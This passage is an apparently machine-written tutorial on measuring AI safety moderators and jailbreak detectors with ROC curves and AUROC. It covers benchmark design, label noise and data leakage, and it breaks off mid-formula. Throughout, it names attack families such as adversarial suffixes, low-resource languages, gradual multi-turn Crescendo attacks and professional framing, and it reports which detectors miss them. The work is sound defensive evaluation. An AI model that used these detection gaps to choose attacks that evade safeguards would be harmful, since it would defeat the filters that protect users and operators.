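# Evaluating AI Safety Moderators with ROC Curves Across Adversarial Prompt Sets

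## Moderator scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

A safety moderator is a classifier that scores the prompts entering a language model, or the responses leaving it, by how harmful or how much like an attack they look. The system's operator sets a threshold, and the system blocks any text that scores at or above it. Research papers also call moderators guardrails, guard models or detectors. Developers add them because training a language model to refuse harmful requests does not stop all jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past that training. Moderators also screen for prompt injection, in which text from a user or a retrieved document contains instructions meant to override the application's.

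A moderator can err by letting an attack through or by blocking a harmless request. Blocking a harmless request is harder to recover from than a needless refusal by the language model itself. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) points out that a user can sometimes rephrase a request the model has refused, whereas a blocked prompt never reaches the model. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how the two errors trade off at every possible threshold, and the area under it (AUROC) summarizes the curve in one number.

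### Kinds of moderator

The oldest kind of moderator is a text classifier with a fixed list of labels, such as OpenAI's Content Moderation API or Google's Perspective API. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) describes these classifiers as poor at adapting to new categories of harm and unsuited to long conversations. Developers still build small classifiers for narrower jobs, usually by fine-tuning an encoder, which means taking a network that converts text into numbers but doesn't generate text, and training it further on labelled examples. Shire and Kim fine-tuned two encoders, DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3, to detect prompt injection, and ran them alongside several ready-made detectors, including PromptGuard 2, which has only 86 million parameters. A classifier of this kind outputs one number per label, and the number for "attack" serves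 as the score.

Generative guard models are much larger. Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, is a language model that takes a text and a list of hazard categories as input and generates a verdict, "safe" or "unsafe". According to *ExpGuard* (2026), the first Llama Guard is a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, the third a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, and WildGuard a tuned Mistral-7B. Other generative guards include ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard. Because the verdict is a word, evaluators usually use the probability the model assigns to "unsafe" when generating the verdict as the score. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) notes that many of these models run considerably slower than encoders or probes, and that the raw numbers behind their verdicts do not work as probabilities without further adjustment.

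The template around the text is also part of the set-up. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) gave Llama Guard 3 each item as the only user message in its standard template, with its fourteen default hazard categories. A different list of categories would have changed the input and could have changed the score.

Instead of using a specialised model, an operator can prompt a general-purpose language model to act as a judge. The instructions describe the policy, and the model answers yes or no, or rates the prompt from 1 to 10. This approach needs no training data, whereas fine-tuned guards need fresh data and retraining whenever the policy or the domain changes, as *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) observes. However, a ten-point rating has only ten possible values, so a large test set will contain many tied scores.

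A probe classifies a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while it processes text, rather than the text itself. The probe in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) takes 4,096 of these numbers from Llama-3.1-8B and passes them through six layers to two outputs. It has 12.6 million parameters, 0.16% as many as the model. On BeaverTails, a dataset of labelled responses, it reached an F1 of 82.7% (F1 combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flagged items that are harmful), against 84.4% for the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard and 71.8% for Llama Guard 2. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) fits a simpler probe, a single linear direction, from 100 examples per class. Related detectors use other internal signals, such as gradients, which training uses to adjust a model's weights.

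Probes take little compute because they reuse activations the language model has already computed. This also means that a probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on. It cannot screen a prompt before that model starts processing it, and operators who access a closed model through someone else's interface cannot use it. *COGNIT-Guard* cites these limitations as reasons to prefer a standalone moderator, and proposes one.

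### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

All these designs can produce a score, a number that is higher for more suspicious inputs. *LxCIM* (2025) distinguishes models whose output only ranks the inputs from models whose output is a calibrated probability, so that about nine in ten inputs scored 0.9 are attacks. Moderator scores often look like probabilities because they lie between 0 and 1, but they are not calibrated. A cut-off of 0.5 is the natural choice only when the scores are calibrated and the two kinds of error are equally harmful.

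The moderator flags an input if its score is at or above the cut-off, called the threshold. Each decision has one of four outcomes. A flagged attack is a true positive (TP), and a missed attack is a false negative (FN). A flagged benign prompt is a false positive (FP), and a benign prompt that passes is a true negative (TN). Four quantities are calculated from the counts of these outcomes.

- The true-positive rate, TPR = TP / (TP + FN), is the share of attacks that the moderator flags. Other names for it are detection rate, recall and sensitivity.
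- The false-positive rate, FPR = FP / (FP + TN), is the share of benign prompts that it flags.
- Precision, TP / (TP + FP), is the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks.
- The base rate is the share of attacks among all the prompts that arrive.

TPR uses only the attacks and FPR only the benign prompts, so neither depends on how common attacks are. Precision, however, falls as attacks become rarer, even when TPR and FPR stay the same.

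Errors occur because the scores of the two groups overlap. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, use eye pressure as an example. Eyes with glaucoma usually have higher pressure than healthy eyes, but some healthy eyes have high readings and some diseased eyes have low ones, so no threshold separates the two groups perfectly. Moving the threshold therefore raises or lowers the true-positive and false-positive rates together. In their breast cancer screening example, a doctor who acts on an estimated probability of 0.05 finds 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flags 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 finds 95 of the cancers but wrongly flags 50 of the healthy women. The evidence is the same in both cases, and which threshold is better depends on how harmful misses and false alarms are.

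### A ROC curve from nine prompts

Suppose a moderator scores four attacks at 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and five benign prompts at 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 flags three attacks and one benign prompt, so TPR is 3/4 and FPR is 1/5. Precision is also 3/4, since three of the four flagged prompts are attacks (the base rate here, 4/9, is far higher than in ordinary traffic). Raising the threshold to 0.75 lets through both the benign prompt at 0.70 and the attack at 0.60, so FPR drops to 0 and TPR to 2/4.

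Each such pair of rates is an operating point. The full ROC curve starts at a threshold above every score, where the moderator flags nothing, and adds a point as the threshold drops past each prompt. Each newly flagged attack raises TPR by 1/4, and each newly flagged benign prompt raises FPR by 1/5.

| Threshold | Prompt newly flagged | FPR | TPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| above 0.95 | none | 0 | 0 |
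| 0.95 | attack | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0.80 | attack | 0 | 2/4 |
| 0.70 | benign | 1/5 | 2/4 |
| 0.60 | attack | 1/5 | 3/4 |
| 0.40 | benign | 2/5 | 3/4 |
| 0.30 | attack | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0.20 | benign | 3/5 | 1 |
| 0.10 | benign | 4/5 | 1 |
| 0.05 | benign | 1 | 1 |

With FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical, these points form a staircase from the bottom left corner to the top right. A threshold of 0.5 gives the same point as 0.60, because no prompt scores between the two.

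The area under the staircase is the sum of five columns, one for each benign prompt. Each column is 1/5 wide, and its height is the share of attacks that scored higher than that prompt. Two of the four attacks scored higher than the benign prompt at 0.70, three scored higher than the one at 0.40, and all four scored higher than the other three benign prompts. The area is (2/4 + 3/4 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5, which is 0.85.

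Counting pairs of one attack and one benign prompt gives the same AUROC. Four attacks and five benign prompts make 20 pairs. The attacks at 0.95 and 0.80 each outscore all five benign prompts, the attack at 0.60 outscores four, and the attack at 0.30 outscores three. The attack therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, or 0.85. AUROC is thus the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign prompt, with ties counted as half.

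A moderator that scores at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that scores every attack above every benign prompt has an AUROC of 1. A value below 0.5 means that the moderator tends to score benign prompts above attacks. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested the detector HiddenDetect on Llama-3 in *Beyond AUROC* and measured an AUROC of 0.090 for one group of attacks. When an attack from this group was paired with a benign prompt, the detector rated the benign prompt as more suspicious about nine times out of ten.

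### Same ranking, different decisions

The pair count uses only the order of the scores, not their sizes or the distances between them, so applying the same strictly increasing transformation to every score leaves AUROC unchanged. *proxymate* (2026) gives a one-line proof: if h is strictly increasing, then h(a) is greater than h(b) exactly when a is greater than b, so every attack that had the higher score in its pair still has it.

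Decisions at a fixed threshold have no such protection. Squaring the nine scores keeps their order but pulls them all down, so that 0.70 becomes 0.49 and 0.60 becomes 0.36. Taking square roots keeps the order and pushes them up. With the threshold left at 0.5, the results are these:

| Scores | TPR at 0.5 | FPR at 0.5 | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 3/4 | 1/5 | 0.85 |
| Squared | 2/4 | 0 | 0.85 |
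| Square roots | 4/4 | 2/5 | 0.85 |

One version misses half the attacks and the next catches them all but blocks two in five harmless prompts, yet both have the same ROC curve and AUROC. *Population and Empirical PR Curves for Assessment of Ranking Algorithms* (2018) shows that for every threshold on the old scores, the transformed threshold on the new scores produces the same true and false positive rates. A threshold of 0.25 on the squared scores (0.5 squared) therefore restores the original decisions. Leaving the threshold at 0.5 selects a different operating point on the same curve.

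The transformation must be strictly increasing because one that merges different scores creates ties, and ties can change the area. If the moderator reported only its decision at 0.5, as a 1 or a 0, the attack would score higher in 12 of the 20 pairs and tie in 7, so AUROC would be 15.5/20, or 0.775. An evaluator who keeps only a guard model's "safe" or "unsafe" verdicts loses information in this way. The transformation also has to be the same for every prompt. If a change in the system raises the scores of long prompts but not those of short ones, some pairs will change order, and AUROC will probably change.

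*Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) concludes that the curve and its area measure a classifier's potential, and that measuring its actual value in a given application requires other methods. A moderator's poor results can therefore have two causes. If the ranking is good but the threshold is badly placed, moving the threshold is enough. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* attributes Llama Guard 3's poor results in one test condition to this problem. If the ranking is poor, no rescaling of the scores will help, and *proxymate* recommends retraining, new features or a different model. A threshold fixed on one dataset can be badly placed for another even when AUROC holds steady.

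### Where the method came from

ROC analysis began as a way to evaluate radio and radar receivers. In the early 1950s, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox worked out how an observer can best decide whether a varying voltage contains a signal or only noise. Huijzer.xyz's *The history of the ROC curve* (2024) follows the citations back, and the earliest uses of the term that it found are in reports from 1953. It found no evidence for the common claim that the curve dates from radar work in the Second World War.

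Psychologists adopted ROC analysis because it separates two things that a count of correct answers mixes together. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, calls them discriminability, or how well an observer can tell signal from noise, and bias, or how readily the observer says yes. A moderator's discriminability depends on its scores and determines its ROC curve, while its bias is set by the threshold, which selects a point on that curve.

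Lusted brought ROC analysis into radiology in 1971. Hanley and McNeil (1982) introduced the pair-counting reading of the area to that field in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, building on earlier results by Green and Swets and by Bamber. Their worked example has the same form as the nine prompts. One reader rated the brain scans of 109 patients, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Comparing every abnormal scan with every normal one, and scoring each comparison 1, 1/2 or 0, gave an area of 0.893. They also stressed that the result assumes nothing about the shape of the two score distributions. This is useful for moderators because their scores often cluster near 0 and 1.

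Bradley (1997), in *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, recommended the area under the ROC curve over accuracy as a single-number measure of a machine learning classifier. By the time Fawcett (2006) wrote *An introduction to ROC analysis*, a guide for researchers, ROC graphs were common enough in the field that the guide warned of misconceptions and pitfalls in their use.

### Adversarial prompt sets

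Unlike diseases, which do not change in response to a new scanner, attackers adapt their prompts to get past moderators, and they have many methods to choose from. "Attack" is therefore a much less uniform category than "abnormal scan", and the measured TPR depends heavily on which attacks are in the test.

An adversarial prompt set is a collection of attack prompts for testing a moderator. Its prompts often all belong to one attack family, meaning that one method produced them or they come from one source. Tehabsim and colleagues used twelve families, including prompts with added suffixes, prompts in Zulu, persuasive paraphrases and jailbreaks collected from real users. Prompts with the same harmful intent can look entirely different from one family to the next, and a signal that helps detect attacks from one family may be absent from another.

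In their Llama-2 results, the better detector depended on the prompt set. One detector measured perplexity, which is roughly how improbable a stretch of text is under a language model. On a suffix family labelled SAA, it had an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.882 for a linear probe. Averaged over all twelve families, the perplexity detector scored 0.574 and the probe 0.950. An evaluator with only the SAA prompts would have picked a filter that does little better than chance on the average family. Even the twelve families cover only known attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues assumed an attacker who submits published prompts without adapting them to the detector, and Shire and Kim made a similar assumption.

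Benign prompts need the same variety, because every pair compared includes one. One of Shire and Kim's detectors had an F1 above 0.98 on held-out data similar to its training data, but that test did not reveal that the detector would flag about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related subjects. The researchers chose these prompts from public collections to provoke false alarms, so the figure does not estimate the false-positive rate in ordinary use.

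## Choosing the attack prompts and the benign prompts

Some of the best-known collections of attack prompts, such as AdvBench's list of 520 harmful requests, contain no benign prompts. Running a moderator on such a collection at a fixed threshold gives a TPR but no ROC curve, because calculating an FPR requires benign prompts. A moderator that flagged every input would have a TPR of 100%. To compute AUROC, the evaluator has to add benign prompts from another source. These matter as much as the attacks, because AUROC measures how often the moderator scores an attack above a benign prompt.

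Collections with both kinds of prompt can still have too few benign ones. The evaluation split of WildJailbreak, which *CT0* (2026) used to test a fast moderator, has 2,000 attacks and 210 benign prompts. Each false alarm adds about half a percentage point to the FPR, so an FPR of 1% would mean only about two false alarms. Zero false alarms is also weak evidence of a low FPR when the set is small. Several models in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) flagged none of 125 benign prompts, yet the 95% confidence interval for their FPR extends to 2.9%. By the same calculation, lowering the upper limit to 1% would require about 370 benign prompts with no false alarms.

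### Three kinds of benign prompt

Curated instructions come from datasets such as Dolly, Alpaca and OpenOrca, which developers assembled to train or test assistants. A typical example is a question about the difference between hardwood and softwood. These prompts test whether a moderator avoids flagging plainly harmless text, and most moderators do. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard flagged 11 of 805 prompts from the curated set AlpacaEval, and two other detectors flagged one prompt each.

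Real user traffic comes from chatbot logs, and the usual public sources are ToxicChat and WildChat. These logs give the best available estimate of the FPR in ordinary use, although one chatbot's users may not resemble another's. Not all of the prompts are benign. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, 2026) checked their WildChat sample by hand and found jailbreak templates and role-play safety tests. They kept these conversations because real traffic contains them, so some of the false alarms in their results may be correct detections. Tehabsim and colleagues removed WildChat prompts with explicit jailbreak markers, and their results barely changed.

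Hard-benign prompts are harmless but resemble attacks in wording or form. The prompts in OR-Bench and the benign prompts in WildJailbreak are of this kind. For *GUARDSET-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a language model write prompts that broke specific safety rules, then rewrite each one on the same topic so that it complied. Prompts like these test whether a moderator responds to intent or only to vocabulary. They don't measure how often it errs in ordinary use.

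How hard benign prompts are to classify depends on the moderator and on where the prompts came from. In *HE-Guardrail*, Llama Guard flagged 2.2% of OR-Bench prompts, only slightly more than the 1.4% it flagged on AlpacaEval, whereas *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports a guard that blocked 76–81% of an adversarially chosen benign set. When Shire and Kim retrained their detectors on hard-benign examples, false alarms nearly vanished on the prompts curated for the benchmark but largely remained on those from outside collections.

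The moderator under test should not be used to choose the benign prompts. *0%, 45%, or 99%* describes a study of guards for images and text in which the researchers kept only benign images that the guard had passed as safe, and regenerated any prompt it wrongly flagged. This filtering produced the study's FPR of 0.0–0.4%.

Tehabsim and colleagues used all three kinds of benign prompts but kept them separate. They set thresholds on either 200 Dolly prompts or about 1,000 prompts from ToxicChat or WildChat, measured false alarms on 500 other prompts from each of those two real-user sources, and reserved OR-Bench as a difficult control. If they had combined all the prompts into one benign set, the AUROC would have depended on the proportion of each kind.

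### How easy benign prompts raise AUROC

In the earlier example, four attacks and five benign prompts gave an AUROC of 17/20, or 0.85. Suppose the evaluator adds five more benign prompts, all about cooking, and the moderator scores every one below 0.05. All four attacks outscore all five new prompts, which adds 20 correctly ranked pairs and raises AUROC to 37/40, or 0.925. Adding 45 such prompts instead of five would raise it to 197/200, or 0.985. At a threshold of 0.5, the moderator would still miss the same attack and block the same harmless prompt, but the FPR would fall from 1 in 5 to 1 in 50.

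In general, AUROC on a mixed benign set is the weighted average of the AUROCs on its parts. If a share *w* of the benign prompts is easy and the rest hard, then

AUROC = *w* × AUROC(easy) + (1 − *w*) × AUROC(hard).

A moderator with an AUROC of 0.99 on easy benign prompts and 0.70 on hard ones will have an overall AUROC of 0.961 if a tenth of the benign set is hard, and 0.845 if half of it is. Both figures are correct, but readers cannot interpret either without knowing the mix. Reporting a separate AUROC for each kind of benign prompt avoids this problem.

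Sheta and colleagues measured how large the effect can be. They used the same detector and the same 537 human-written jailbreak conversations throughout, and changed only the benign conversations. AUROC was 0.98 with 183 benign conversations that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written about topics such as cooking and travel, but 0.76 with 2,000 conversations from WildChat.

The two benign sets also differed in length, so realism does not explain all of that drop. The synthetic conversations were mostly two turns long, while the researchers sampled WildChat conversations to match the attacks in length. Their detector scores a conversation by its most suspicious stretch, so a longer conversation has more chances to score high. Unless the benign prompts match the attacks in length, language and format, AUROC partly measures how well the moderator tells long texts from short ones, or emails from chat messages.

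### Attack families and how many prompts each needs

AUROC on a pooled attack set is likewise the average of the family AUROCs, weighted by family size. In the Llama-2 tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, six of the twelve families had 500 prompts each and the other six had between 19 and 80. The smallest family would get 0.6% of the weight in a pooled AUROC and 8.3% in a plain average over families. Neither weight is based on how often attackers use the method, so results for each family are more informative than either average.

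Broad categories such as "jailbreak" or "harmful request" are too coarse to serve as families. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested a probe on datasets it had not been trained on. The probe detected 90.8% of AdvBench but 42.8% of HarmBench, although both consist of harmful requests. Accuracy varied more within categories than between them. Grouping prompts by source or method keeps these differences visible.

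Small families give imprecise detection rates. When the true rate is near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points with 19 prompts, 14 with 50 and 4 with 500. Tehabsim and colleagues included only families of at least 50 prompts in their list of serious detection failures. Fifty is a reasonable minimum for spotting a family that a moderator almost entirely misses, but it is far too few to tell a detection rate of 60% from one of 70%.

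A family should also contain only the kind of prompt it is named after. Sheta and colleagues ran Crescendo, an automated attack that approaches a harmful goal gradually over several turns, on 200 objectives. It succeeded on 149 and crashed on 51, and for the crashed runs only the original harmful request was saved. On the 149 successful attacks, their detector's best setting had an AUROC of 0.502, no better than chance. Including the 51 crashed runs raised it to 0.586, because a blunt request is easier to detect than a gradual approach.

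### What counts as harmful

Each prompt must be labelled harmful or benign, but the line between the two differs across datasets. Kang and colleagues observe that organisations mostly devise their own risk categories, and that the same category can mean different things in different settings. For example, a privacy violation on social media differs from one in a human resources department. Evaluators must also decide how to label borderline prompts. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) counted a ToxicChat prompt as harmful if it had either the toxicity tag or the jailbreak tag, and also counted prompts marked "needs caution" in the Aegis dataset as harmful. An evaluator who labelled the "needs caution" prompts benign would get a different AUROC from the same scores.

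"Harmful" and "attack" are also different labels. WildJailbreak labels prompts by intent, so a prompt that uses a jailbreak's role-play framing to ask for something innocent is benign. A detector built to recognise jailbreak framing would flag the same prompt, which is correct under that detector's definition of an attack.

People who apply the same definition still disagree. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had annotators relabel prompts from WildGuardMix, a common training and test set for guard models. The new labels matched the old ones for 72.5% of the prompts. Another 15.2% changed from safe to harmful, and 12.3% changed from harmful to safe. Changes from safe to harmful were more common among adversarial prompts (18.7%) than among the other prompts (7.0%).

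Errors of this size lower the measured AUROC of even a perfect moderator. Suppose that a tenth of the prompts labelled benign are really attacks, and that a moderator scores every real attack above every harmless prompt. A prompt labelled as an attack will always outscore the correctly labelled benign prompts, but it will outscore the mislabelled ones only about half the time. The measured AUROC is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. The errors distort results more at low false-positive rates, because the mislabelled prompts score highest among those labelled benign. An evaluator should read the highest-scoring "benign" prompts before trusting a false-positive rate near 1%.

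Finally, the label has to describe the text the moderator sees. BeaverTails labels a question together with its answer, so the same question can be safe in one row and unsafe in another. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) collected 41,944 pairs of prompts and responses and found that the prompt's label agreed only weakly with the label of the whole exchange, mostly because models answered malicious prompts safely. Only 509 of its 6,000 prompts drew a harmful response from any model. Labels on prompts suit a moderator that screens prompts, but they do not show how much harm it prevents. Tehabsim and colleagues limited their claims for this reason. They audited 40 model responses that an automated judge had marked as harmful, and only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

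### Duplicates and shared requests

A set of 500 prompts may contain far fewer than 500 independent tests. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that more than 45% of AdvBench's prompts were near-identical to others in the dataset, at a similarity of 0.95. A moderator that catches one such prompt will probably catch its near-copies, so the detection rate looks more precise than it is and gives extra weight to the subjects the dataset repeats.

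Prompts that look different can also contain the same request. The prompts in the released version of the suffix family SAA all contain one request and differ mainly in the suffix. Tehabsim and colleagues built a replacement with 850 different requests, each with a suffix from the original data. They scored both versions with MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of reference prompts.

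| Model whose activations MTK reads | AUROC, one request | AUROC, 850 requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| Mistral | 0.981 | 0.978 |
| Llama-3 | 0.918 | 0.851 |
| Vicuna | 0.850 | 0.745 |

The single request had made the detector look better than it was on two of the four models. The replacement is also imperfect, because the researchers did not re-optimise the suffixes for the new requests, and 520 of the 850 requests, including near-copies, come from AdvBench.

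Removing duplicates is the simplest remedy. When many prompts legitimately share a goal, the evaluator can keep them but treat each goal as one unit. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) did this with a dataset of multi-turn attacks. They put all conversations with the same goal in the same split, so no goal appeared in both training and testing.

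### Leakage from training into testing

Duplicates do more damage when one copy is in the moderator's training data and the other is in the test set. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) audited its own guard after training and found that 21.3% of the 1,964 prompts in the Aegis-2.0 test set overlapped with the training data, including 176 verbatim matches. The overlap was 27.1% for a Russian prompt-injection set and 3.2% for ToxicChat. The training data had already been filtered, but with looser rules at some stages than at others. A stricter rule had removed too many benign examples that only shared a topic with something else.

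Evaluators commonly look for overlap beyond exact matches in two ways. First, they search for long runs of shared words. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) found many short runs shared between its training and test texts but none of ten words or more, and concluded that no test item had leaked verbatim. Second, they convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and find the most similar training example for each test prompt. In *StepGuard* (2026), the most similar training example had a similarity below 0.90 for at least 99.7% of test instructions.

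Both methods miss some cases. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, discussions and synthetic variants of test items can remain in the training data after exact duplicates are gone. The *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* audit could not detect translated or disguised prompts.

Leakage between datasets can also make a classifier seem to generalize better than it does. Qiu and Li trained a classifier on each of four datasets and tested it on the other three. Two of the datasets, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, share prompt texts, so the test data for one contained prompts from the development data for the other. The classifier's AUROC was 0.981 in one direction between these two datasets and 0.970 in the other. It ranged from 0.595 to 0.841 in the remaining ten transfers. The mean AUROC was 0.764 across all twelve transfers and 0.722 without the two contaminated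 ones.

Shared text probably doesn't fully explain the two high values. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak also contain similar kinds of prompt, whereas the other two datasets consist of question–answer pairs and of attacks written in ciphers. Similar prompts also make a transfer test easier than it sounds. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) trained a guard on WildGuardMix, tested it on WildJailbreak and called the test out-of-domain. Qiu and Li drew their own splits, so the overlap in that test may be smaller or larger, but the out-of-domain label still requires a check for shared text.

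### Leaving out whole datasets

Even when a dataset has no duplicates, a moderator can learn to recognise which dataset a prompt came from instead of what makes it an attack. To measure how much this inflates results, Fomin trained linear probes for four language models on a benchmark of 18 public datasets, which together contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and injections hidden in emails, code and the output of software tools. The benign sources include Enron's email archive and several instruction datasets.

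The usual way to test such a probe is five-fold cross-validation. The evaluator shuffles all the prompts, divides them into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until each part has served as the test. Shuffling puts prompts from every dataset on both sides of the split. In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, the evaluator instead trains on all datasets but one and tests on the one left out, then repeats this for each dataset. (Fomin merged one small dataset into another with the same format, which left 17 rounds.)

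| Language model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin gives the gaps as 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points, although the figures for the smallest model imply 16.9. The four models look practically equal under cross-validation but not under leave-one-dataset-out evaluation. Official test splits were no better than cross-validation, because their prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts. On the six datasets that have official splits, the Llama-3.1-8B probe reached an AUROC of 0.997.

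The loss varied by dataset. When the probe had not trained on the dataset being tested, its accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.7% on SafeGuard and from 94.5% to 69.1% on jayavibhav. The results also depended on the language model. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool output, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none.

Part of the explanation is that many of the datasets contain only one class. Six of the 17 are entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so any feature that identifies one of these datasets also identifies the label. For instance, all the password-extraction prompts begin with the same system instruction about a secret password. A probe that recognises that instruction will classify them all correctly without using the text of the attack. To check how recognisable the sources are, Fomin trained a second classifier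 to identify the dataset from the language model's internal features. It was right 96.6% of the time, against 5.6% for a baseline guess among 18.

Single-class datasets are not the only cause of the gap between the two methods. On five datasets that contain both classes in reasonable proportions, the gap was 12.5 points of accuracy. Fomin also removed individual features whose usefulness depended on particular datasets, but AUROC barely changed because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

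Seven standard remedies failed to close it:

| Attempted fix | Change in leave-one-dataset-out result (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Training against an adversary that guesses the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting datasets by the inverse of their size | −1.0 |
| Weighting by the inverse square root of size | −0.5 |
| Balancing the attack categories | −0.8 |
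| Balancing attacks and benign prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Deleting 22 dataset-dependent features (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

The second row is the most informative. Removing the directions that identify the dataset from the activations raised accuracy by 21 points on one set of email injections and lowered it by 34 on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing (−0.02 points), so the directions that identify the dataset must also carry some of the information that separates attacks from benign prompts.

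The pooled AUROC needs careful interpretation because it combines scores from seventeen separately trained probes. A dataset containing only attacks has no benign prompts, so the calculation compares its scores with those that other probes gave to benign prompts in other datasets. The probes may not score on the same scale (the best threshold varied widely between datasets), and this mismatch may explain some of the lost AUROC. It can't explain all of the loss, because AUROC still ranged from 0.994 down to 0.655 within single mixed datasets, where one probe scored both classes.

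Fomin states several other limits. The method measures how well a classifier handles unfamiliar data, not how well it handles attackers who adapt to it. The result also depends on which datasets are in the collection, because leaving one out is too easy a test if others were built the same way. When Fomin left out whole categories instead, accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, because the classifier could no longer train on AdvBench before being tested on HarmBench, or the reverse. The method also requires training one classifier per dataset, which is quick for a probe but slow for a large guard model. Fomin does not propose a way to close the gap that the method measures.

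### Public prompts and new ones

Leave-one-dataset-out works only for someone who trains the moderator. An evaluator who downloads a finished guard model cannot remove a dataset from its training, and often does not know what it was trained on. The alternative is to write new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public datasets and 145 new. The new attacks mostly placed a harmful request in a plausible professional setting, such as business or research. The study recorded only verdicts, not scores, so it has no ROC curves, and its accuracy figures depend on both how well each model ranks prompts and where its built-in threshold is set.

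Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concludes that benchmark results can mislead and that the ability to generalize should be the main criterion for guard models.

The two sets also differ in their share of benign prompts. According to the study's totals, about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are benign, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A model that called every prompt safe would therefore be 38% accurate on the public set and 7% accurate on the new one, even though it generalized no worse. Young also published each model's accuracy on all attacks combined. Because at most ten of a model's correct verdicts on new prompts can be for benign ones, a reader can use these figures to calculate a narrow range for the share of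 attacks it detected in each set.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Attacks detected, public | Attacks detected, new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

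These ranges are approximate because the study's counts by source sum to 100 more prompts than its stated total. They still show that the two strongest models in the table detected a far smaller share of the new attacks than of the public ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy, however, fell 26 points because the share of benign prompts was smaller. Its detection rate was about as low on the public attacks as on the new ones.

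It is less certain why the stronger models lost so much. Either contamination, meaning that the public prompts or close copies of them were in the training data, or harder new prompts could produce this pattern. Young acknowledges that the study cannot distinguish these explanations and that its author may have favoured attack styles expected to succeed. Distinguishing the explanations would require new prompts written in the same styles as the public ones, with the same share of benign prompts.

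## Computing AUROC and its uncertainty

Calculating AUROC requires a score for every prompt, not just the verdicts that Young recorded. How to obtain that score depends on the kind of moderator.

### Obtaining a score

A fine-tuned classifier already outputs a score. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three released prompt-injection detectors, using the probability of the attack class as the score. Each model's list of labels shows which class that is, and reading the wrong one would turn an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1. Biswas also cut inputs at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). Text beyond the cut cannot affect the score, so an evaluator should count how many attacks exceed the limit.

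A probe's output can be used directly as the score, but the evaluator has to decide where in the prompt to read the activations. Fomin compared the last token of the user's message with the last token before the model's reply. Using the later token raised accuracy on HarmBench from 42.8% to 65.0%, but lowered it from 71.4% to 29.1% on LLMail, a set of injections in emails.

Before a generative guard model writes its verdict, it computes a number called a logit for every token that could come next. If *u* is the logit of "unsafe" and *s* the logit of "safe", the score is

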